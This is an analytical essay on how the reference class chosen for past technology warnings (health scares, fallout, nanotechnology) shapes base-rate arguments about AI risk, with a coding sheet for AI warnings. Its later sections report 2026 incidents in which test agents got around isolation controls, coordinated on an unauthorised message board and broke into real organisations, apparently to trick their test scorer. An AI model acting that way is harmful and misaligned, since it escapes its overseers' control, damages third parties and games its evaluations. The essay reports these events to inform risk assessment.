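# Choosing which past technology warnings to compare with warnings about AI

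## Why the record of past warnings depends on which warnings are counted

A technology warning is a public claim that a named technology will, or may well, cause a stated harm. People have given such warnings about printed novels, railways, electricity and nuclear weapons, and some researchers now warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or something close to it. Enough time has passed to judge most of the older warnings as true if the harm came or false if it did not. Some remain undetermined because people may have averted the harm, the evidence is disputed, or the technology never arrived. For example, programmers spent years fixing the "Year 2000 bug" in software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the alarm was false or the repairs worked.

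Both sides of the debate about AI appeal to this record. The sceptical version, the argument from past false alarms, runs like this:

- Most past warnings about new technologies proved false.
- The warning about AI is a warning about a new technology.
- So the warning about AI is probably false.

If nine in ten warnings of some kind fail, and nothing else is known about the next one, it is reasonable to expect that it will fail too. The weak point in this argument is the premise that most past warnings failed. Working out what share failed requires a list of past warnings and a rule for deciding which ones to include.

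In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023), for example, use past technologies to argue that fears about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) will fade, and that legislators should hold off on laws aimed directly at it. They describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which few people outside the field know of an invention at first, then campaigners, journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread fear of it, then the public uses it and the fear subsides, and the alarmists move on to something newer. They trace this cycle through printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures.

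Grady and Castro deserve credit for stating how they chose the technologies on their list. Each has a wide range of functions, offers the public new types of content, and makes content much cheaper to produce. Generative AI also has these traits, so the list is a fair comparison for the worry that machine-made songs and stories will ruin public taste. But the traits have nothing to do with how dangerous a technology is, and requiring them automatically excludes nuclear weapons. Grady and Castro also mention "the end of humanity" among the fears that AI has raised, and a history of dime novels is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

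After choosing which technologies to include, a compiler must still decide what counts as one warning. Grady and Castro reproduce newspaper headlines that blamed jazz for the delinquency of girls (1922), suicides (1924), murder (1926) and bodily ailments (1927). If a list held these headlines and one warning that proved true, the share of true warnings would be one in five counting each headline separately, but one in two counting the jazz scare as a single warning. A single text can also contain more than one claim. The composer John Philip Sousa's essay against "mechanical music" predicted the decline of singing, which Grady and Castro call overblown, and complained that record makers were copying composers' work, which they call a legitimate issue. A compiler could count the essay as one false warning, or as a false warning and a sound complaint. Such choices affect the share of past warnings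 judged true, which published lists put at 58%, about a third and zero.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of past warnings chosen for comparison, and its base rate is the share of those warnings that proved true. An estimate that starts from the outcomes of similar cases takes the outside view. An estimate that starts from the details of the case at hand takes the inside view. For AI, those details would be how developers train the systems, what the systems can do and how well anyone can control them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for the outside view after finding that people who plan from details alone tend to underestimate costs and delays. The argument from past false alarms therefore uses a respected method, but it faces a problem long known in probability theory, which is that any single case belongs to many reference classes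 with different base rates.

The English logician John Venn, whose book on the logic of chance first appeared in 1866, explained the problem with an imaginary John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. The share of people who live another year might be 98 in 100 for men aged thirty, 90 in 100 for residents of India and 20 in 100 for men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, but they imply very different chances for Smith. Venn argued that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes, that each attribute puts him in another class, and that logic alone is not enough to choose among these classes.

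Sometimes one class sits inside another, and the narrower one is the obvious choice. In Venn's harder example, neither class contains the other. Suppose a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures don't settle whether an English person with consumption should go. Venn thought a sensible person would decide by the state of the patient's lungs, because lungs probably matter more to health than birthplace does, but he pointed out that this is medical knowledge from outside the figures.

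Like the English consumptive, the AI warning belongs to more than one class. One is press scares about popular new products, most of which came to nothing if Grady and Castro are right. Another is warnings from people who work on the technology they warn about, which may have a different record. Anyone who prefers one of these classes is making a claim about what makes a warning reliable, and that claim needs separate support.

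In the 1930s, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, that class is forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, and a cautious physician will order an X-ray to narrow it further. Reichenbach justified the rule by showing that narrowing the class can make more predictions correct. Suppose an event happens in half the cases in a class, so that always betting on it is right 50% of the time. If the class splits into two equal parts, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in the first and three quarters in the second, then betting against it in the first and for it in the second is right 75% of the time. A split that leaves the frequency unchanged doesn't improve the predictions, so the physician can ignore the first letter of the patient's name.

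A feature of a warning, such as who gave it or how soon the harm was expected, matters if warnings with that feature come true at a different rate from warnings without it. The relevant past warnings are those that share such features with the AI warning.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that treating a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem. He says every major interpretation of probability has some versions that run into the problem and others that avoid it by giving hardly any guidance about what to believe or do. He thinks part of the puzzle goes away once people accept that every probability is conditional on something, but he concedes that it remains unclear which condition to use in practice.

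Data help with choosing a comparison group mainly when there are many predictions to make. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for a system that predicts outcomes for many individuals at once, though they cannot solve it for any one individual. A hospital with thousands of patients can try different groupings and see which predict best. The AI warning is a single case whose outcome is not yet known, and few past warnings closely resemble it.

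### Wide classes and narrow ones

Reichenbach's rule asks for the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. In a class of 200 press alarms about new products, changing the verdict on one alarm moves the base rate by half a percentage point. That rate is stable, but many of the alarms behind it are like the 1927 claim that jazz causes tooth decay. A class limited to warnings of mass death, given by scientists in the relevant field about a technology that did not yet exist, might contain only four cases. These are much more like the AI warning, but changing one verdict moves the rate by 25 percentage points. Venn's advice to keep widening the class as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in similarity is sound, but how to weigh one against the other is still a matter of judgement.

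A participant in the forum discussion of *The technology bucket error* argues that the broad class of technology is the only rational choice for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), because none exists to test and so nobody can assign it to a narrower class. The participant compares this to a bone marrow replacement that kills up to 66% of patients, when all of them would die without it. Patients cannot know in advance whether they will survive, so they go by the overall rate.

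The comparison with a patient supports only part of the objection. The patient does not know his outcome, but he knows his age and diagnosis, and any doctor would use both. Similarly, people can know who is giving the AI warning, what harm they describe and when they expect it, without a finished system to examine. The objection does show that nobody should narrow the class by a feature that is itself a guess, as in "technologies that turn out to be uncontrollable."

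### What a base rate is for

A base rate is a starting probability. Evidence about the specific warning should then raise or lower it, by an amount that depends on how much more or less likely that evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false.

Suppose the starting rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 warnings, then, 50 are true and 950 are false. Suppose also that a certain kind of evidence, perhaps a laboratory demonstration of the mechanism behind the harm, turns up for 80% of true warnings and 8% of false ones, so that it is ten times likelier when the warning is true. It will turn up for 40 of the true warnings and 76 of the false ones. Of the 116 warnings with such evidence, 40 are true, or about 34%. The same sum is quicker in odds:

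prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/19 × 10 = 10/19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

On these numbers, the sceptic is still right that the warning is probably false, but a one-in-three chance of a very grave harm would not reassure many people. The result also depends heavily on the starting rate. The same evidence raises a starting probability of 1% to about 9%, one third to about 83%, and 58% to about 93%.

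The factor of ten is an assumption here, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that factor, which depends on how much we can learn about later systems from current systems and experiments. It is also easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. Someone who has already narrowed the class to warnings from people who build the technology cannot multiply the starting rate because AI's builders are worried, since that rate already accounts for their worry.

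*Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes a starting rate of zero because the base rate for human extinction is zero, though it grants that the past is a limited guide. No evidence can raise a starting rate of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The reasoning confuses the number of past extinctions with the probability of a future one. Human extinction may be possible even though it has not happened, and if it had, nobody would be left to record it. The proposal also changes the reference class, without saying so, from warnings about technology to the whole of human history.

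### The request for a dataset

To find out which features separate true warnings from false ones, someone would have to list past warnings and record the features of each. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech panic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write), asks for such a dataset. The post responds to Grady and Castro's report and argues that such reports leave out technologies people had good reason to fear, with nuclear weapons as the main example, and treat worries about AI as no better founded than the claim that electricity would destroy society.

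The post's author most wanted the spreadsheet to record whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology. Another variable was rigour, meaning whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. The post suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers who could finish the spreadsheet in about two months.

The rigour variable would be hard to record fairly, because a coder who knows whether a warning came true will find it difficult to set that knowledge aside. The post's author was also not neutral, having wanted an answer to sceptics and held that the claim of a more than 1% existential risk from AI (a risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future) stands up well to scrutiny. With a threshold that low, the two sides can talk past each other. A sceptic who estimates the chance at 5% can say that the warning is probably false, and the post's author can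 agree and still think that 5% is alarming.

One comment under the post cites the fear of self-replicating nanotechnology in the early 2000s as the false alarm closest to warnings about AI, partly because some of the same people later took up AI risk. A dataset of this kind would have to include that case, so a narrower class does not automatically favour those who warn about AI.

Web searches found no dataset that meets the post's specification, although they could have missed an academic preprint or an unpublished spreadsheet. The closest collections have selection rules that lean in opposite directions. Pessimists Archive collects newspaper clippings of old technology scares, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". A collection of warnings about beneficial innovations will contain few true ones, however many past warnings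 were true overall. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, keeps a list of "warning signs" from other technologies, meaning key events that activists used to argue that a technology had important risks. That list starts from events that influenced the public and policy makers, so a warning that nobody acted on is unlikely to appear in it.

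## The datasets of past technology warnings

Five features could make a past warning a close match for the warning about AI: who gives it, whether the harm is new, whether anyone can undo it, whether the technology acts by itself or people misuse it, and how soon the harm is expected. A useful dataset would record all five, along with a verdict on each warning.

Two research projects have judged dozens of past warnings one by one. Both arose from disputes over health and environmental regulation, and neither concerned AI. They supply two of the three published rates, 58% and about a third. The other rate, zero, comes from 26 alarms that the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected to compare with warnings about global warming.

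### Lawless's cases and Mazur's verdicts

Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) examines in detail 45 episodes after the Second World War in which news reports about some technology alarmed part of the public. His team picked them from more than 200 such episodes, aiming for a representative set but following no strict criteria. They did exclude routine accidents such as industrial fires, occupational hazards such as mine disasters and, with one exception, matters of government security.

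When Lawless wrote, scientists had had only a few years to study some of the alleged harms. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur judged 31 of the cases again with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. All were health warnings from between 1948 and 1971, including warnings about fluoride in drinking water, the pesticide DDT, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. J. W. Anderson, in a review of the same title in the magazine *Resources*, explains that Mazur chose old cases because the verdicts on many of them had changed since 1977. Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid, meaning that they pointed to a real health threat, and that 13 were not. That gives the rate of 58%, which would move by about three percentage points if one verdict changed.

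Mazur reached a verdict on all 31 cases, 18 one way and 13 the other. He expected critics to object that experts can legitimately disagree about a hazard, so any verdict depends on politics. He answered that scientists usually reach a consensus if they have enough time. This answer works well for a chemical that people kept using for decades, but less well when somebody acted on the warning. Mazur (1996) recounts in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* that a mass protest against radioactive fallout ended in 1963, when the American and Soviet leaders agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Nobody can observe what another thirty years of those tests would have done.

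Mazur also coded the cases to see whether the true warnings had looked different from the false ones at the start. He considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the press covered it. The source made a difference, and warnings were more likely to prove true if they came on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of coverage made no difference, and warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were valid about as often as the rest. These cases therefore give no reason to discount warnings about AI for being heavily covered or hyped, though with only 31 cases Mazur could easily have missed a modest effect.

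Mazur's coding clearly covers only the first of the five features. Someone compiling a dataset could use the case summaries and case studies in his book's appendixes to start coding the other four.

Lawless started from news reports, which left a larger gap in his cases because they exclude warnings that reporters ignored. A reviewer for the library magazine *Choice*, quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, pointed out that there was no comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true.

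From 1925 the American doctor Harrison Martland published studies of women who had painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes on their tongues. Eighteen of them had died by 1931, and Martland warned that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton could kill. The dial-painting industry changed its methods, but Mazur writes that few people applied the lesson about tiny doses more widely. Doctors went on using X-rays for acne and infected tonsils, and researchers found decades later that the tonsil treatment caused thyroid cancer. Martland had aimed his warning more at quack radium cures than at his colleagues. If many true warnings like his went largely unnoticed, a list that starts from news coverage will give too low a rate of true warnings. But nobody knows how many false warnings went equally unnoticed, and leaving those out would make the rate too high.

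### The 88 alleged false alarms

The second project began with a complaint from critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. These critics say that the principle produces needless rules. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on early warnings that had led to no preventive action. While preparing it, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none that they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for examples themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) presented the results again for the agency, with newer evidence on some cases.

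The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, several by writers who think society worries too much about such risks. The largest source is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), and 28 of the 88 entries cite its 1998 edition.

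A case therefore entered this list because a sceptic had dismissed it. The list omits warnings that hardly anyone now disputes, such as the one about thalidomide (a sedative that caused birth defects), so its share of true warnings should be lower than in a fair sample.

The rule for verdicts leans the other way. On the definition that Hansen and Tickner use, a case is a regulatory false positive only if it meets two conditions:

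- Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Paying for more research does not count.
- Later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the scale they borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, high confidence begins at 67%.

To apply the second condition, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for articles in scientific journals. If expert panels disagreed, they tended to reject the claim that the alarm was false. Their full list breaks down like this:

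| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or the environment are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Never regulated | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but no authority acted on it | MMR vaccine and autism |
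| Too narrowly defined | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Acting against the risk creates a different risk | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks make up 32% of the list, matching the published rate of about a third. They outnumber the four false positives seven to one, but this doesn't mean the sceptics were wrong seven times out of eight, because the other 56 cases fall into neither group.

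The claim that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine causes autism, for example, is in the "never regulated" group because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so this warning would count as false in a dataset. Nuclear power is in the "too narrowly defined" group because, in Hansen and Tickner's view, critics who stressed the low risk to people living near the plants had neglected radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. This doesn't settle which warnings about nuclear power came true, though it may be a good reply to the critics. Nitrites stop bacteria in cured meat from causing botulism, but they can also form carcinogens in the body. American regulators cut the amount in bacon and required an additive that blocks the reaction. This looks like a sound warning that led to a successful fix.

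Even the four false positives need some care, because two of them are warnings about diseases rather than about a technology in the usual sense. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. The epidemic never came, and some people who took the vaccine developed a rare neurological disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before.

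The remaining two cases are food irradiation and saccharin. American regulators were slow to permit food irradiation, although the evidence showed that the food was safe to eat. Saccharin is a sweetener that gives rats bladder cancer by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators were justified in introducing a warning label on saccharin, because nobody could have known at the time that rats were a special case. So classifying a warning as false does not show that people were foolish to take it seriously.

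Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real risks that nobody acted on in time. That would be hard to establish from these cases, since nobody searched for false negatives in the same way. The list also includes none of the five features. It names the authors who dismissed each warning, but not who gave it or when they expected the harm.

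### How far the verdicts depend on the judge

The two lists overlap, and the verdicts on the shared cases often differ. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book as a source for seven of their alleged false positives but accept none of them as false positives. They class two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If both were among Mazur's 13 invalid warnings, adopting their later verdicts would raise his share of valid warnings from 58% to about 65%.

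The review in Resources classes the American cranberry scare of 1959, over a weedkiller that might cause cancer, as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as undecided. The example of power lines may help explain why such classifications differ. According to the publisher's summary of Mazur's book, it is widely agreed that research does not support claims that their electromagnetic fields noticeably increase leukaemia, but Hansen and Tickner class electromagnetic fields as undecided.

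These positions are compatible because they use different standards. Under the first, a warning fails if good studies don't find the harm; under the second, only if scientists are confident there is none, and a small effect is very hard to rule out. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A standard that strict will always leave a large undecided group.

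The verdicts led to an exchange in *Risk Analysis*, which had published the 2007 article. L. A. Cox asked in the title of a comment whether the regulatory false positives were "True, False, or Uncertain?", and Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that reading the scientific literature is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but they remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

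"Slightly" may be an understatement. If another researcher moved eight of the 32 undecided cases into the false group, and regulators had acted on all eight, the number of false positives would triple. If the same eight turned out to be real risks, the rate of true warnings would rise from 32% to 41%.

### What the lists lack for a comparison with AI

Almost everything in these lists is about health or pollution. Mazur's cases are all health warnings, and Hansen and colleagues searched only for examples in health and the environment. Neither list has warnings about war, mass unemployment or the loss of political control. Mazur's list includes nuclear weapons, the example that people worried about AI mention most readily, through the health effects of testing. This is probably partly because Lawless excluded matters of government security.

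Few of the 88 cases involve worldwide harm. The clearest examples are global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which Hansen and Tickner class as real risks. Both warnings were right, but two cases are too few to give a base rate for warnings of worldwide harm.

Technologies that act or spread by themselves are even rarer. Genetically modified organisms come closest, because living things can reproduce without anyone's help, and Hansen and Tickner leave that case undecided. AI Impacts' list of warning signs is more promising, since it covers medical research on viruses as well as genetically modified organisms, nuclear power and fossil fuels. But each entry is an event with a date, a place and a description. A compiler would still have to find out what people predicted based on the event and judge whether they were right.

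The verdicts also take little account of how bad the harm was. Hansen and Tickner call something a "real risk" if there is a hazard and some exposure to it. They put acid rain in that group because a 1996 US government assessment found damage to certain very sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations in the eastern United States. The same assessment found no known harm to most forest ecosystems. The list has a single entry for acid rain, which covers both the correct warning that it would damage sensitive forests and the incorrect warning that it would destroy America's forests.

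Mazur's label "valid" has the same weakness. During the campaign against nuclear tests, the chemist Linus Pauling claimed that each series of tests releasing 10 megatons' worth of fission products might kill 100,000 people, a figure Mazur quotes. A judge could call the warning about fallout valid because fallout harms health, without deciding whether Pauling's number was even roughly right.

People disagree about AI mostly over the size of the harm. Many sceptics would accept that AI systems will injure some people, which would be enough to make the warning true by the standard of these lists. The rates of 58% and 32% are estimates of how often an alleged hazard turned out to exist. Predicted catastrophes could have reached their predicted scale much less often, and neither list contains the information to calculate that rate.

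## Describing the AI warning that past cases must match

Anyone looking for past warnings that resemble the AI warning first needs to decide which AI warning they mean. Many people would start with the one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in May 2023. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

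This sentence is hard to match with any past case because the signatories named a technology and a harm but no mechanism or date. Strictly speaking, they recommended a priority rather than making a prediction. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, in which they mention a "broad spectrum" of risks and explain that a succinct statement should make it easier to voice concern about the most severe ones. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described "numerous pathways" to harm on this scale, including the use of AI to create bioweapons.

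A scientist could sign the AI warning out of fear of terrorists with an engineered virus, or out of fear that AI would escape its developers. Past warnings about germ warfare are a reasonable comparison for the fear of terrorists, but warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology are a much closer match for the fear of escape.

### Three claims that go by the name of AI risk

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provide wording that is easier to work with. More than 100 experts contributed to their survey of the evidence, which appeared in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. They divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms that result from widespread use across society. Under these headings they discuss eight risks, from scams to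 the weakening of people's critical thinking. Four of the eight supply the material for three claims, which look like this when written out as warnings:

1. AI systems will, or may well, come to operate outside anyone's control, with catastrophic results that could include human extinction.
2. People will, or may well, use AI to carry out biological or cyber attacks that do great harm.
3. AI will, or may well, displace workers on such a scale that employment and wages fall substantially across the economy.

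Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They think this would require three conditions. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, either because training gave them goals nobody intended or because somebody told them to. And people would have to run them where they had enough access to do serious damage.

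In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. They also found that experts disagree widely about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. A coder should therefore attribute the claim that extinction is plausible to the experts who hold it, not to everyone who contributed to the survey.

Bengio and colleagues set aside a slower process in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop controlling events. Some writers also call that loss of control, but it would come about through ordinary use, without any system evading anyone, so it needs to be coded separately.

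The evidence on misuse of AI for biological weapons comes mostly from tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, but it is unclear how much protection those barriers offer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

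Some evidence on cyber attacks comes from real operations. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI had so far mainly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack.

On jobs, they cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of the tasks. The figure is not a forecast of unemployment. Some economists expect only modest effects. The displacement claim comes from others, who argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks.

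### The coding sheet

At the top of the coding sheet go the exact wording of the warning, its date, the people who gave it and the size of the harm they described. The five features follow, with a rule for each:

- Builder: yes if the people giving the warning include someone who develops the technology or does research in the field that produces it.
- Novel: yes if, on the date of the warning, the harm had never occurred by the stated mechanism at the stated size.
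- Irreversible: yes if nobody could undo the harm within a human lifetime. Deaths on a large scale count.
- Route to harm: the technology's own action, misuse, accident, or side effect of ordinary use.
- Time horizon: within 20 years of the warning, or later.

The four routes to harm are agency, misuse, accident and side effect. In an agency warning, the technology acts, spreads or reproduces in ways its makers did not choose and cannot stop. In a misuse warning, people use the technology to do harm on purpose. In an accident warning, the technology fails in a way nobody wanted, as when a reactor melts down. In a side-effect warning, the technology works as its users intend but also causes harm, as when cars pollute the air.

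A completed column is the profile of one warning. The three AI claims have these profiles:

| Feature | Loss of control with catastrophic results | Biological or cyber attacks using AI | Large-scale displacement of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Yes. AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement | Yes. AI developers say they cannot rule out that their models would help | No. The version coded here comes from economists |
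| Novel | Yes. No machine has ever caused a catastrophe by escaping control | Biological: yes, for a man-made pandemic. Cyber: no, because serious attacks are common | No. Earlier machines displaced many workers |
| Irreversible | Yes. People could not regain control, or could not bring back the dead | Biological: yes, because of mass deaths. Cyber: usually no, because people can restore systems | No. Workers and wages have recovered from earlier waves |
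| Route to harm | Own action | Misuse | Side effect of ordinary use |
| Time horizon | Within 20 years, by the dates that many who give the warning expect | Within 20 years. Attackers already use AI | Within 20 years. Some early effects may already be visible |

Several of these entries could reasonably be different. The builder entry depends on whose warning the sheet describes. Computer Weekly reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum of "civil unrest" unless governments and companies soften the effect of AI on jobs. His entry is no, but it would be yes if the head of an AI company gave the same warning.

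Whether a harm counts as novel depends on how narrowly the coder describes its mechanism. If the mechanism is "people use AI to spread a disease", the harm is novel simply because AI is new, and nearly every early warning about any technology would count as novel too. Describing what happens without naming the technology avoids this problem. A pandemic started on purpose would then be novel, but a small biological attack would not, with or without AI, because in 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists and killed five people.

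The bigger problem in that column is that the answers for biological and cyber attacks differ on two of the five lines, so anyone who wants a base rate for the misuse claim should split it into two warnings and find past cases for each.

The displacement column would also change if the claim were more extreme. Bengio and colleagues note that past periods of adjustment to automation caused significant hardship, and that many workers later saw strong gains in real wages. That record supports the entries "not novel" and "not irreversible" for a wave of job losses like earlier ones. It supports them much less if AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, because there may be no new jobs for displaced workers to move into. Job losses of that kind would be novel, and perhaps irreversible.

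The time horizon is the least well-supported entry for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues give no date and call the timing "unusually ambiguous". A coder who used only their survey would have to write "not stated", so the table's entry relies on statements by other people who give the warning. The twenty-year boundary is also arbitrary, but this matters little as long as the coder fixes it in advance and applies it to past warnings too.

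### How date and size change the entries

In February 2026 it was still reasonable to say that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) had never attacked a real organisation without a person directing them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in a survey he chaired, knew of no real-world cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and their examples of models disabling oversight came from laboratory simulations. Some of the evidence was new even then. Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

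In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

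OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how to trick the software scoring their test. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

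The news prompted Anthropic, another AI developer, to search its own records. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet connection, but somebody had left one open by mistake. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to do what people intend.

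These incidents are a useful test of the line for the route to harm, because a coder could record them either as accidents or as the technology's own action. "Accident" fits the open connection and the false instructions. It is a weaker fit for the four test runs in which an older Anthropic model recognised that its target was real and carried on. The OpenAI case is closer to the technology's own action, because the agents had to find and exploit unknown security flaws to get out.

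In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave weight to both readings of the OpenAI case. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

AI agents have broken into real organisations that no person had told them to attack. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, advised clients that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. A warning that AI may take unauthorised action against outsiders is therefore no longer new.

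A warning of catastrophe by the same route still is. OpenAI stopped the tests, and nobody had to fight for control of anything larger than some computer systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by severity. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work and the harm is large in scale. Nothing that happened in July comes near that. Three versions of the loss-of-control warning show how much depends on size:

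| Version of the warning | Novel in February 2026? | Novel in August 2026? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside organisations, and people stop them | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems escape control, and people regain it at extreme cost | Yes | Yes | Depends on the damage |
| AI systems escape control and humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sheet should also record which definition of loss of control applies. The UN panel uses the term for any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". A coder could argue that the July attack met this definition for several days, but it did not meet the one used by Bengio and colleagues, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so definitions can differ even between sources that involve the same person.

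None of this changes the entry for an earlier warning. The 2023 statement was a warning of a novel harm when the signatories made it, and it stays one whatever happens later. Coders should treat past warnings the same way. For instance, once eighteen radium dial painters had died, a further warning about their work was not a warning of a novel harm, even though the first one may have been.

The change could affect the base rate if warnings about harms that have already happened on a small scale come true more often than other warnings. Narrowing the class for that reason and then adjusting the rate for the July attack would count the attack twice. The adjustment can still use details that the coding left out, such as how the agents organised themselves.

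### Mistakes in choosing the profile

A past warning should match the AI warning on features such as the route to harm, not on how famous the technology is. Nuclear weapons come up often in arguments about AI, and the 2023 statement mentions AI alongside nuclear war, but its signatories were comparing how much attention the two dangers deserve. The coding sheet classes a warning that governments will start a nuclear war as a misuse warning, so its route to harm matches that of the claim about biological attacks, not the claim about loss of control.

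Sceptics make the same mistake when they answer fears of extinction by pointing to workers who feared new machinery and later found other jobs. That history is relevant to job displacement but has almost no relevance to whether people can control AI. People who argue that AI is or isn't an ordinary technology are also comparing technologies when they need to compare the claims made about them.

One way to avoid this is to hide the name of the technology and read only the profile. The loss-of-control profile then describes someone building a technology who warns that it will act in ways its makers cannot stop and do novel, irreversible harm within 20 years. Some warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology fit that description better than most warnings about nuclear weapons do, although far fewer people remember the nanotechnology warnings.

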